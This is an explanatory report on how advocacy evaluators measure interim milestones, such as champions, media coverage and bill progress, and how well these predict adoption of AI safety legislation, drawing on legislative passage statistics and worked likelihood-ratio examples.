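# Interim milestones that predict success of AI safety policy advocacy campaigns

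## What is an interim milestone, and what would it mean for one to predict success?

A policy advocacy campaign is an organised effort to get a government to adopt, change or block a policy. It may involve a single charity or dozens of groups that agree on little except one demand. The usual goal is adoption, the moment a policy becomes binding, for example when a president signs a bill or an agency issues a final regulation. Adoption can take years, and many campaigns never achieve it. In the meantime, campaigners and their funders look for interim milestones, or markers, which are observable achievements short of adoption that people take as evidence of a campaign's prospects.

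AI safety campaigns ask for very different things. The mildest proposals would require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers. A letter to the US Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asks for more. It calls for binding government-written standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to regulate more strictly than Congress does. The Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative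 Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

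### Outputs, interim outcomes and wins

An output is something the campaigners do themselves, such as holding a meeting or mailing a briefing. An interim outcome is a change in somebody else, such as a lawmaker who had no view last year now backing the measure in public. A win, strictly speaking, is the adoption of the measure.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has produced both outputs and interim outcomes. Its briefings of about 140 lawmakers, which its staff describe in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, are an output. By 5 May 2026, 125 UK parliamentarians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Those signatures are interim outcomes. ControlAI's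 staff value them because a public stance is a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. The group also drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill's introduction is another interim outcome, but the bill is still some way from becoming law.

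Campaigners do not always distinguish interim milestones from policy change. Anna Williams, a consultant who evaluates advocacy, warned fellow evaluators that people in the field use "wins" for endorsements from public figures, favourable proposals and votes as well as for laws, and that a win in this sense "may or may not have a meaningful relationship to actual policy change". One philanthropy she worked with replaced the word with "policy adoption", meaning that decision-makers had adopted, approved "or otherwise agreed to" the policy. Even this definition arguably includes a measure that a minister has only agreed to in a speech and that the next minister can drop.

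Evaluators also define terms differently. The Harvard Family Research Project's *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* treats getting an issue onto the policy agenda as a policy goal, on a par with adoption. A hearing or debate binds nobody, so it is better treated as a milestone when forecasting adoption. The guide also uses "champion" for any high-profile person who publicly advocates for an issue. In the narrower sense, a policy champion is a government official who uses their time and standing to get a measure adopted, which many people who would sign a statement would not do.

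### Why funders began asking for interim outcomes

The idea of tracking interim outcomes came mostly from American foundations in the 2000s. In 2002, the Alliance for Justice, a US advocacy organisation, and the Rosenberg Foundation looked for a practical way to evaluate advocacy but found little research to draw on, according to Egbert and Hoechstetter's *Evaluating Nonprofit Advocacy Simply*. In 2005, the Alliance published its own guide, *Build Your Advocacy Grantmaking*, which Egbert and Hoechstetter describe as the first of its kind.

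The difficulty was largely timing. *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities* (Guthrie, Louie and colleagues, 2005), a study for the health funder The California Endowment, pointed out that a typical grant lasts a year or two while a change in the law takes longer. A funder who looks for policy change when the grant ends will nearly always find none. Grantees and foundation staff were dissatisfied with counts of flyers mailed and wanted milestones that showed a shift in the policy environment, such as greater awareness among legislators. *A Guide to Measuring Advocacy and Policy* (Reisman, Gienapp and Stachowiak, 2007) described funders making opposite mistakes, with some counting newspaper articles and public service announcements and others expecting new legislation within one to three years. Trustees and donors were also pressing for more accountability.

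Interim outcomes also seemed a fairer way to judge campaigns than legislation alone. In *What's Different About Evaluating Advocacy and Policy Change?*, the evaluator Julia Coffman gives the example of the Million Mom March, which brought as many as 750,000 people to Washington in 2000 to protest against weak gun laws. The march did not change gun policy, at least not right away, but it left behind a national network of 75 chapters. A friend of Coffman's who had never been politically active became a key figure in one of them. An evaluation that looked only at legislation would have missed these results. That is a good reason to record interim outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the 75 chapters made a gun law more likely.

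Much of this literature has the same gap. The Harvard Family Research Project tells readers to select interim outcomes that "must be achieved before the policy goal(s) can be accomplished", and lists options such as media coverage, new champions, public will and political will. More than 50 funders, evaluators and advocates helped refine the list, which is a good way to pool experience but does not establish that campaigns with these outcomes win more often than campaigns without them. A Nonprofit Quarterly adaptation of the 2005 study makes a related criticism of the Alliance for Justice's framework, which had the longest list of sample benchmarks of the six compared but did not explain how one outcome leads to another.

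The best-known attempt to put the outcomes in some order is a grid. Coffman (2008), in *Foundations and Public Policy Grantmaking*, drew the first version for the board of the James Irvine Foundation, and Coffman and Beer (2015), in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, turned it into a one-page planning tool. One axis of *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* is the audience, running from the public through "influencers" (journalists, business leaders, other advocacy groups) to the decision-makers themselves. The other is how far the campaign wants to move that audience: to awareness of a problem or a solution, to the will to do something about it, or to action. With an illustrative outcome in each cell, it looks like this:

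| | Public | Influencers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Constituents write, call and march | Organisations lobby together | The legislature votes |
| **Will** | Voters think the issue worth acting on | Editorial boards back the measure | A legislator publicly supports it |
| **Awareness** | More people recognise the problem | Journalists know the issue | Legislators know the proposal |

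Coffman comes close to treating the grid as a forecast, with the odds of success improving towards the top right. She writes that awareness alone rarely drives policy change, and that strategies aimed at will or action "generally are thought to have better chances of success". This is plausible, but she is describing what practitioners believe. She also estimated that most foundation money for policy work went to raising awareness and building public will, because those activities felt less risky. If so, funders were mostly watching the part of the grid furthest from the policy decision.

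### The path of a bill

Some milestones are stages set by a legislature's rules. In the US Congress, a member drafts a bill, typically with help from the chamber's lawyers, and introduces it. The chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair picks the few bills the committee will formally consider. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Party leaders largely decide which bills reach the House floor. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The second chamber must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

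Many bills do not follow the usual sequence, and a bill can advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). So a hearing is not something that "must be achieved" first, even though it often appears on lists of interim outcomes. Introduction, the earliest step, can also be followed by little progress. The Sanders and Casar bills were both formally introduced in September 2026, and in November The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported no progress beyond referral to a committee for either bill.

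In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the government normally has a majority in the elected chamber, and the hard choices about a bill are made before it is introduced. A department that wants a bill must bid for a slot in the year's legislative programme. A cabinet committee assesses the bids based on the need for each bill, its fit with the government's priorities and how far the department has developed it, according to the government's guide *Legislative process*. The King's Speech then announces the programme. The House of Commons rarely defeats a government bill. It last did so at second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, in 1986, and at third reading in 1977, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*.

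Most of the contest over a bill is therefore finished by the time a British minister introduces it, but has barely begun when an American senator introduces one. Although Sobel's bill is British, it is closer to the American case because it is a private member's bill without government backing, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### What prediction means, in counts

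Suppose 40 out of 1,000 bills pass. All figures in this example are invented. The base rate, which is the chance that a bill passes when we know nothing specific about it, is 4%.

If 40 of 1,000 bills pass, a rare marker found on 60% of the bills that pass and 10% of those that fail would appear on 24 that pass and 96 that fail. Of the 120 bills with this marker, 20% pass, compared with 4% of all bills. A common marker found on 90% of the bills that pass and 80% of those that fail would appear on 36 that pass and 768 that fail. About 4.5% of those 804 bills pass, so the common marker barely helps predict whether a bill will pass.

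| | Rare marker | Common marker |
|---|---|---|
| Winners who have it | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Losers who have it | 96 of 960 (10%) | 768 of 960 (80%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.125 |
| Chance of passing with it | 24 of 120 (20%) | 36 of 804 (4.5%) |
| Chance of passing without it | 16 of 880 (1.8%) | 4 of 196 (2.0%) |

The likelihood ratio is the share of winning campaigns with the marker divided by the share of losing campaigns with it. Multiplying a campaign's starting odds of winning by this ratio gives its odds once the marker is observed. The starting odds here are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. A ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 24, which is a one in five chance of winning, while a ratio of 1.125 barely changes them.

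Someone who studied only the 40 successes would wrongly conclude that the common marker was the better predictor, because nine in ten of them had it and only six in ten had the rare one. Retrospective case studies of successful campaigns are open to this error because they leave out the most important figure, the share of failures that had the same marker. The common marker is useful only as a warning when it is missing, since the bottom row of the table shows that a bill without it has half the average chance of success.

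Even a bill with a good marker can be unlikely to pass if the base rate is low. At a base rate of 4%, a bill with six times the usual odds of passing still has only a 20% chance. If 400 of the 1,000 bills passed, the same rare marker would indicate an 80% chance (240 of 300). The base rate also depends on what one counts. If a campaign brings back the same bill in five successive Congresses and wins on the fifth try, the success rate is 20% counting bills and 100% counting campaigns.

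A useful milestone must also come early enough to distinguish campaigns that are likely to succeed from those that are not while there are still decisions to make. Passage by both chambers predicts a presidential signature very well, but it comes far too late to help a funder decide whether to renew a grant.

### Predicting is not causing

A marker can predict adoption without helping to cause it. The Congressional Research Service observes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority there, so a markup predicts adoption partly because the votes already exist. A campaign that talked a chair into scheduling a markup without those votes would have the marker but not the support that made it informative. Similarly, the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement may have been persuaded by the briefings, or they may have been worried already. Whether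 the briefings persuaded them hardly matters to a forecaster as long as the pattern holds, but it matters a great deal to a campaigner deciding where to spend next year's money. It is also hard to establish, because advocacy has no "control group", as Guthrie and colleagues put it.

Markers can also become less predictive when campaigners pursue them directly. Coffman cites an estimate that Congress was receiving 200 million constituent messages a year, more than 1,000 a day for each member, many of them from websites that let supporters send a form email in seconds. Some offices responded by making senders solve a small maths problem first. Lawmakers could presumably learn more from the number of letters they received when each one took much longer to write.

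Interim milestones can be steps in the legislative procedure, such as introduction, markup and a floor vote, or conditions around it, such as public concern, a broad coalition, a determined champion and a friendly majority. Some steps are required for any bill to pass, and because fewer bills reach each successive step, a bill's chances tend to rise as it advances, at rates that vary by legislature. No rule requires any of the conditions, so only comparing successful campaigns with failed ones can show whether they matter.

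The two can move in opposite directions. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that this makes major action on AI more likely, although overriding a veto would still take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. But the election did not advance any AI bill, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that are still pending when the old Congress ends in January 2027.

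## How are the milestones measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Legislatures record the formal steps of a bill, so anyone can check whether a committee held a markup. There is no official record of the conditions around the bill, such as whether it has a determined champion, so someone has to judge them, often the campaigners themselves.

### Rating champions

Coe, Shaleva and colleagues (2021), in *Champions for ‘Life’*, reviewed how organisations track the champions they cultivate. They did the work at Itad, a consultancy, for the Gates Foundation, drawing on more than 170 documents and 40 interviews. Most tracking systems record a champion's actions, because an outsider can verify them. Coe and colleagues found no ready-made scale that they could recommend to a small organisation, so they suggested one:

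| Level | What the champion has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has expressed support, for example by signing a declaration |
| 2 | Has taken low-level action, for example by agreeing to take part in an event |
| 3 | Advocates proactively, for example by asking questions in parliament |
| 4 | Shows leadership, for example by generating media and political debate or requesting meetings with decision-makers |

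Campaign staff collect the evidence from their own meetings, partners and news alerts, and usually keep it in a spreadsheet. A small organisation can follow about 30 people this way, but may miss changes among everyone else. The parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement reached level 1 by signing, and would have to do more to reach a higher level.

Itad's *How to measure the progress and impact of champion building strategies*, a blog post based on the review, labels the same four levels "likelihood of impact". That label goes beyond the evidence, since the review offers the scale only as a reasonable suggestion. Itad also acknowledges that existing frameworks rate champions' actions but do not track what those actions lead to. Coe and colleagues write that the links to outcomes therefore "tend to be assumed or claimed, rather than evidenced". They expected it to take at least four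 years to get robust evidence that champion building had worked, but they knew of no long-term review of any such programme.

The Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, developed a more detailed checklist. *Champions and “Champion-ness”* (Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro, 2010) presents it as a "reasonably objective" way to measure what potential champions do, but describes experience with it as preliminary. A version for members of Congress, published in *Advocacy Evaluation* (Devlin-Foltz, Fagen and colleagues, 2012), gives each action 1 to 5 points. Attending an event earns 1 point, signing a letter to policymakers 2, giving a supportive interview in the national media 3, helping to organise an event 4, and meeting policymakers to raise the issue 5.

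The points reflect a hypothetical client's opinion of which actions matter most. Two people who agree about everything a lawmaker has done could still produce different scores if they count different actions or award different points. Coe and colleagues think this somewhat limits the checklist's supposed advantage, its objectivity. They suggest a simpler rating scale may be preferable, since checklists are also time-consuming to maintain.

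### Panels of advocates

Another approach is to ask several advocates what they know about each lawmaker. *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* (Coffman and Reed, 2009) describes a method that the Harvard Family Research Project developed because the usual indicators of support, such as counts of bills, co-sponsors and votes, seemed inadequate. At least three to five advocates rate each lawmaker's support and influence, each from 1 to 4, and their own confidence in those ratings from 1 to 3. They can agree on a rating as a group, or rate separately and average the results.

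The method takes little extra work because advocates already gather this information as they campaign. In one state campaign, advocates rated every member of both legislative chambers once a year.

Coffman and Reed give no figures for how well raters agreed. Agreement would be easy to test if raters scored lawmakers separately, whereas a group rating hides any disagreement. A proper test would compare the raters' scores as well as the order in which they place lawmakers. If one advocate scores three senators 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, they agree on the order but not on any of the scores, and they would give a funder different counts of supporters.

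The confidence rating only partly makes up for this. It distinguishes direct contact with a lawmaker from third-hand gossip, but colleagues in the same campaign may all have heard the same gossip. *ROMPER* (Grant and Smart, 2024) includes a formal test of consensus in its three-round online method for expert panels, but those experts rate policies rather than politicians.

### One lawmaker at two dates

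Suppose a campaign wants Representative Lane, a first-term member of the US House, to support a bill that would require AI developers to report serious incidents. By March, Lane has attended a briefing at the campaign's invitation, posted a supportive comment online and signed a letter urging colleagues to back the bill. By September, Lane has also given a supportive interview on national television, spoken about the bill at a conference and met the committee chair to press for a hearing.

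| Instrument | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Itad level (1–4) | 2 | 4 |
| Aspen points, highest single action | 2 | 5 |
| Aspen points, all actions added up | 4 | 15 |
| Advocates' rating of support (1–4) | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Advocates' rating of influence (1–4) | 1 | 1 |

The meeting with the chair puts Lane at the top of the Itad scale and scores the maximum 5 points on the Aspen checklist. The advocates' rating of support is less clear. A lawmaker who is "favorably disposed" gets a 2 and one who occasionally takes action gets a 3, so the March rating depends on whether the panel counts signing a letter as action. If it does, Lane would get a 3 in March and the panel would record no progress by September.

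The overall score also depends on how the scores for individual actions are combined. In the original Aspen design, it is the score of the lawmaker's most valuable action. Suppose Lane had skipped the interview, the speech and the meeting, and signed five more letters instead. The highest-action score would stay at 2, but the running total would reach 14, almost the same as the total for the much more useful activity in the table.

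If Lane then meets some AI developers in October and comes out against the bill, the total stays at 15 unless the campaign adds a deduction, because the published Aspen checklist has no negative points. The advocates' rating of support falls to 1, which is also the rating for a lawmaker who has never mentioned the issue. *Measuring Political Will*, by Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett, describes a version with separate ratings for "against", "leaning against" and "neutral", which makes it more suitable for a campaign with organised opponents.

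Lane's influence rating can change without any work by the campaign. It depends on six criteria, including membership of the majority party, seniority and a seat on a key committee, and Lane meets none of them. If an election gave Lane's party the majority and Lane then joined the key committee, the rating would rise from 1 to 3. But if the chair refused to schedule a hearing, which could kill the bill, none of the scores in the table would change.

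There is some evidence that advocacy can raise scores like these. The United Nations Foundation split newly elected members of the US House into two similar groups and lobbied only one, using at least five kinds of advocacy activity with each member. Its staff scored the actions members then took to support vaccines and malaria prevention. Coe and colleagues report that the lobbied group took three times more actions than the control group, a statistically significant difference.

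This evidence is stronger than that from most advocacy evaluations. But keeping the records took a full-time staff member, and the result covers two campaigns aimed at newcomers to Congress. The trial tested whether lobbying changes what lawmakers do, not whether bills with higher-scoring supporters are more likely to pass.

### Bellwether interviews

Campaigners may overestimate how much other people think about their issue. Bellwether interviews are meant to correct for this. An outside evaluator interviews influential people who follow a broad range of policy, such as legislators, journalists and business leaders, without telling them in advance which issue the interview is about. At least half of the interviewees should have no special connection to the issue.

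The evaluator might begin by asking which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda, to see whether the interviewee mentions the campaign's issue unprompted. Later questions cover how familiar the interviewee is with the proposal, who supports and opposes it, and how likely it is to be adopted within five years. The Harvard Family Research Project first used the method to evaluate a ten-year programme promoting universal preschool in California. Its evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, which would be a lot of work for a small campaign.

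Joelle Cook, an evaluator at Organizational Research Services, used the method before and after a publicity campaign for library funding. Repeating the interviews shows whether an issue has risen on the agenda, but not why. Coffman and Reed suggest that if the interviews include people unconnected to the issue, any awareness is more likely to come from advocacy. This seems doubtful for AI, which is constantly in the news. A state budget official might have named AI as a top issue in late 2026 without ever having come across a safety campaign.

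Coffman and Reed also write that bellwethers' opinions have "predictive value". An evaluator could test this with the five-year question by checking later whether the policies that bellwethers thought likely were adopted. Coffman and Reed do not report such a check for California.

### Media counts, network maps and bill trackers

A media count is the number of stories that mention an issue or a campaign in a given period. Evaluators may also read the stories to see how journalists frame the issue. LFA Group's *Advocacy Evaluation Mini-Toolkit* (2013) offers a quicker alternative in which campaigners rate coverage from 1 (none) to 7 (a high-profile issue). The toolkit does not define "moderate" or "good" coverage, so two people could rate the same month's news differently. A count is easier to repeat if everyone uses the same search terms and outlets.

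An accurate count of mentions can still give a misleading picture of a campaign's influence. *Refining advocacy assessment* (Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley, 2017) draws on five years of evaluating advocacy at ODI, a British think tank. In one case, a search for a campaign's name would have understated the role of an institution that worked mostly behind the scenes but was widely credited with helping to bring about substantial changes. In other cases, thousands of media mentions were not enough to change attitudes or policy.

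Network maps show who works with whom. Evaluators or advocates map the people and organisations involved, using interviews or a formal analysis of their connections, and can redraw the map later to see what has changed. An AI campaign could use one to see whether unions and child-safety groups had started working with AI safety groups. Coffman and Reed give a less political example, in which the charity CARE mapped its own systems for gathering and sharing evidence.

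The accuracy of a map depends on what people disclose, and many important conversations in advocacy are private. Buffardi and colleagues also found that the same few people moved between charities, government agencies and funders over their careers. A map of organisations could therefore show a new alliance when somebody had only changed jobs.

Bill trackers, which follow a bill through the legislature, are the most reliable of these instruments because the introduction, co-sponsors and votes are on the public record and anyone can correct a mistake. Deciding which bills to include still takes judgement. A tracker that counts every bill mentioning AI will show far more activity than one limited to frontier AI safety. Trackers also show little while a bill waits in committee, when a campaign most needs to know how it is doing.

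### Self-scoring, shifting labels and incentives

LFA Group advises advocacy organisations to collect data on interim outcomes from themselves and their partners. It argues that polls, media tracking and interviews usually take too much work, and that insiders know how the campaign is unfolding. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to improve next month's strategy, but weaker if the same data will go to a funder, and LFA Group promises in its toolkit that tracking activities "will impress your funders".

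The resulting bias does not always favor the campaign. Buffardi and colleagues point out that both sides of a private conversation may have reasons to exaggerate or play down its influence, so an evaluator may not know which way an account is slanted. For example, a campaigner might want credit for a senator's change of mind, while the senator would rather be seen as having decided alone, so a standard discount for optimism would not correct the bias.

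What counts as a milestone can also vary, because the same event can be a tactic in one account and an outcome in another, as Buffardi and colleagues observed. Training local groups to lobby, for instance, may be a way to win a policy or one of the programme's goals. LFA Group's toolkit similarly lists the number of coalition members as an activity and new alliances as an interim outcome. A campaign could therefore report the same ten new members as evidence of both effort and progress.

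The threshold for a "win" may also change during a campaign, as interim objectives are met or become infeasible. More reporting won't necessarily solve this problem. Buffardi and colleagues calculate that four-page quarterly updates from 25 sites add up to 800 pages in two years, and the updates often vary in quality and are hard to compare.

If a funder judged Lane's campaign by total Aspen points, the campaign's staff would have an incentive to collect five easy signatures rather than spend months trying to get one meeting with the chair. Losing campaigns can collect easy signatures too, so the likelihood ratio would move towards 1. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen describe a related problem within coalitions, where every group will claim credit for a win if only one can get it, which can damage the alliance. These warnings come from practitioners, who did not measure how often these problems occur.

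Another problem is that many of the scales assume lawmakers first become aware of an issue, then support it, then act, as in the grid by Coffman and Beer. Coe and colleagues object that this sequence bears little resemblance to what researchers know about why people change their behaviour. A lawmaker might vote for an AI bill as part of a deal over something else without going through any of the earlier levels.

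### How evaluators respond

One response is to bring in outsiders. In a 2011 essay, the political scientists Mark Schmitt and Steven Teles stressed the limits of quantifiable metrics and the need for evaluators with deep political knowledge, according to Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that her organisation's evaluators already verified advocates' claims with policymakers, peer groups and the media.

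Outside checks of this kind make it harder to claim influence that didn't exist, but they take a lot of time and resources. This was true when the evaluation group Innovation Network followed a US immigration reform campaign in real time, according to the Global Family Research Project. At the busiest point, in spring 2006, the evaluators felt unable to interview the campaign's leaders, so they began holding debriefs after each intense period instead.

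Another response is contribution analysis, in which evaluators assess whether a campaign helped to bring about a change without giving it sole credit. Kane, Levine and colleagues set out the steps in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. Evaluators state the causal claim, write down how the campaign was supposed to work, and list rival explanations. They then gather the existing evidence, test the claim against it, look for more evidence where the case is weak, and revise their account.

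In Lane's case, the claim might be that the campaign's briefing led to the meeting with the chair. Rival explanations would include a request from party leaders, letters from constituents or a widely reported AI accident. An evaluator could ask Lane's staff when they first sought the meeting. If they sought it before the briefing, the claim would look much weaker.

Contribution analysis works well against exaggerated claims of credit, but it does not show whether a marker predicts adoption. An evaluator could prove that the briefing won Lane over and still not know whether bills with a supporter like Lane pass more often. Finding out would require scoring many campaigns in the same way, including ones that later failed. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen ended their 2012 article by asking whether cultivating champions is worthwhile and whether an organisation's capacity for advocacy predicts future wins.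 The 2021 review by Coe and colleagues found no tracking systems that could answer the question about champions.

| Marker | Instrument | Evidence of reliability | Evidence of predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawmaker becomes a champion | Itad scale, Aspen checklist | Others can verify public actions, but the choice of actions and points is subjective | Links to adoption mostly assumed; the one trial tested whether lobbying raises scores |
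| Support grows among lawmakers | Ratings by a panel of advocates | Raters state their confidence; the 2009 guide gives no figures for agreement | The 2009 guide reports no check against adoption |
| The issue rises on the agenda | Bellwether interviews | Unprompted answers reduce bias; the 2009 guide reports no test of consistency | Interviewees make forecasts, but the guide does not compare them with results |
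| Media coverage grows | Story counts, 1–7 rating | Counts are repeatable with fixed search terms; the ratings use undefined terms | Mixed cases: heavy coverage without change, and influence without coverage |
| Alliances form | Network maps | Depends on what people disclose; private contacts are easily missed | The 2009 guide reports no check against adoption |
| The bill advances | Bill tracker | High for recorded steps; which bills to include is a judgement | Testable, by comparing how many bills at each step become law |

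## How much does each step of a bill raise its chance of becoming law?

Members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills between 2001 and 2015, and 2,513 of them became law, a base rate of about 3.6% (Nay 2016, *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*). The rate was 4.3% for House bills and 2.5% for Senate bills.

The rate is low partly because members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass. Roll Call's *Members Offered Many Bills but Passed Few* (2008) describes members using bills to take a public position or make a symbolic gesture. Ron Paul introduced 70 bills in the 2007–08 Congress, including one to end US membership in the United Nations, which never got a committee vote. An AI bill whose sponsor is serious about passing it presumably has better odds than 3.6%, but introduction alone does not show whether the sponsor is serious.

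### Forecasts on the day of introduction

Nay built a statistical model to estimate each bill's chance of enactment. For each two-year Congress, Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses, so its predictions used only information available at the time. One part of the model scored the bill's text. It learned the language of enacted and failed bills separately, estimated which group each sentence of a new bill resembled, and averaged the results. The other part used context, such as whether the sponsor's party held the majority, how long the sponsor had served, the sponsor's committee positions, the number of cosponsors and the bill's subject.

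Nay ran the model twice, once on the bills as introduced and once on their latest versions. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bill that passed above a randomly chosen bill that failed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | At introduction | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.96 |

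When a bill was introduced, its context predicted whether it would become law better than its text did, probably because two similar proposals can have very different prospects depending on who controls the chamber. Having a sponsor in the majority party was one of the strongest predictors in these early forecasts.

A bill's text predicted enactment better in the later data because the text changes mostly when the bill advances. For 87% of the bills, the latest version was still the one first introduced, because they had made no further progress. A new version is therefore a milestone in itself, and the model could use that signal. For example, greater length lowered a bill's forecast at introduction but raised it in the latest data, when a long text was more likely to result from months of negotiation.

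The score of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because some of the latest versions date from shortly before enactment, when a lobbyist following the bill would also have known that it was likely to pass. The score of 0.85 is more relevant to a funder, and it shows that a bill's chances can be predicted fairly well on the first day.

### Why the states differ

State bills pass far more often than federal ones. State legislators introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, and over 30% become law, according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). The paper, from the company FiscalNote, uses more than 1 million bills to build separate models for all 50 states and Washington, DC.

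The models predicted floor action, an earlier step than enactment. A bill counted as a success if it passed its first chamber or had a recorded floor vote. On average, 41% of bills got that far. Always guessing the more common outcome in a given state would have been right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% using only a bill's title and short description, 76% using only information about its sponsors, and 81% using the committee and basic facts about the bill. Combining all of this information raised accuracy to 86%.

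It makes sense that a bill's committee matters, because some committees approve far more of their bills than others. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Activity* found large differences between US Senate committees from 1973 to 2000 and described them as probably due to the committees' different jurisdictions. A campaign can sometimes influence which committee gets its bill by drafting it differently, but this doesn't help if the friendlier committee lacks jurisdiction over the part that matters.

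When Eidelman and colleagues added events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, accuracy rose to 94%. They tested their models by holding back a tenth of the bills at a time, whereas Nay predicted later Congresses from earlier ones, so forecasts of next year's session would probably be somewhat less accurate than their figures suggest.

States also differ widely from the averages. Fewer than 15% of bills reached the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the five most useful pieces of sponsor information in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but ranked below 200th in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and three other states. Having a sponsor in the majority party was the most useful piece of sponsor information in Wisconsin but among the least useful in Texas, where parties are weaker.

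National counts of AI bills are therefore hard to interpret. If legislators introduced most of them in states like New Jersey, a low success rate might reflect those legislatures and have nothing to do with AI. A fair comparison would match each AI bill with other bills from the same state and session.

### Passage rates by step

No single dataset covers every step, so the table below combines several. The rates are for different years and are best treated as approximate.

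| Step the bill has reached | Chance of becoming law in Congress | Chance of becoming law in the states |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 3.6% (2001–15), 2.6% (2021–22) | Over 30% |
| Reported from committee or voted on by a chamber | About 30% (1999–2010) | No comparable figure |
| Voted on by a chamber | 36% (2021–22) | Roughly 75% |
| Sent to the president or governor | 100% (2021–22) | No comparable figure |

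The 1999–2010 figure comes from counts by POPVOX, a website that tracks bills, and the 2021–22 figures for introduction and votes come from *US 117th Congress Data Exploration*. President Biden vetoed nothing in those two years, so every bill that reached him became law. A president facing a hostile Congress would sign a smaller share. The 75% for the states is a rough calculation that divides the share of bills that became law (just over 30%) by the share that reached the floor (41%). Both shares come from Eidelman and colleagues, and they may not cover exactly the same bills.

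In Congress, a bill's chance of becoming law rises most between introduction and a vote. In 2021–22, members introduced 14,219 bills and joint resolutions, of which 1,012 got a vote and 365 became law. All those that became law had got a vote, compared with 647 (4.7%) of the 13,854 that did not become law, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. The odds of becoming law were 1 to 38 at introduction and better than 1 to 2 once a bill had got a vote.

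A floor vote is less informative in a typical state. If 41 of every 100 bills reach the floor and 30 become law, then 11 of the 70 bills that failed also reached the floor, and the likelihood ratio is only about 6. Some steps predict nothing in some states. *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2024) notes that every bill in Colorado gets a hearing, so a hearing there is no evidence that an AI safety group's bill will become law.

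The rates also change over time. The ratio of bills passed to bills introduced in the House rose from 8.2% in 2011–12 to 13.5% in 2015–16, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017). A forecast for 2015–16 based on the 2011–12 rate would have been more than a third too low.

A vote strongly predicts adoption largely because party leaders decide which bills get one. In one half-year tally by POPVOX, members had introduced 4,288 bills and voted down only 7. POPVOX explains that leaders don't usually call votes they expect to lose. So a vote, like a markup, predicts adoption partly because the bill already has support.

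### Cosponsors

Cosponsors are members who formally add their names to a colleague's bill. Campaigns like to count them because the number is public and can rise every week, while a bill may wait a year for a markup.

A bill's final cosponsor count is misleading, however, because bills attract more cosponsors as they advance (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022, *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*). Some of the apparent benefit of having many cosponsors is therefore a result of the bill's progress. In Nay's data, the median bill had 2 cosponsors at introduction and 6 in its latest version. A useful comparison would have to count every bill's cosponsors at the same early point, such as 60 days after introduction.

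Research is mixed on whether having more cosponsors helps a bill advance. *Determinants of legislative success*, by Thomas and Grofman, found that, after accounting for other factors, the total number of cosponsors made no statistically significant difference to whether a bill got through a House committee, but bipartisan support from members of that committee did. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) found that bills with more cosponsors and more supporting organisations were more likely to pass. They also found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups helped a bill gain cosponsors early on, when legislators knew little about it, but had less direct influence later.

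These findings are compatible if the effect of cosponsors depends on the bill's stage. Thirty cosponsors from outside the committee may do little to persuade its chair, but may help once the bill reaches the floor. For an AI bill stuck in committee, adding two committee members from different parties as cosponsors would probably help more than adding ten cosponsors from outside the committee.

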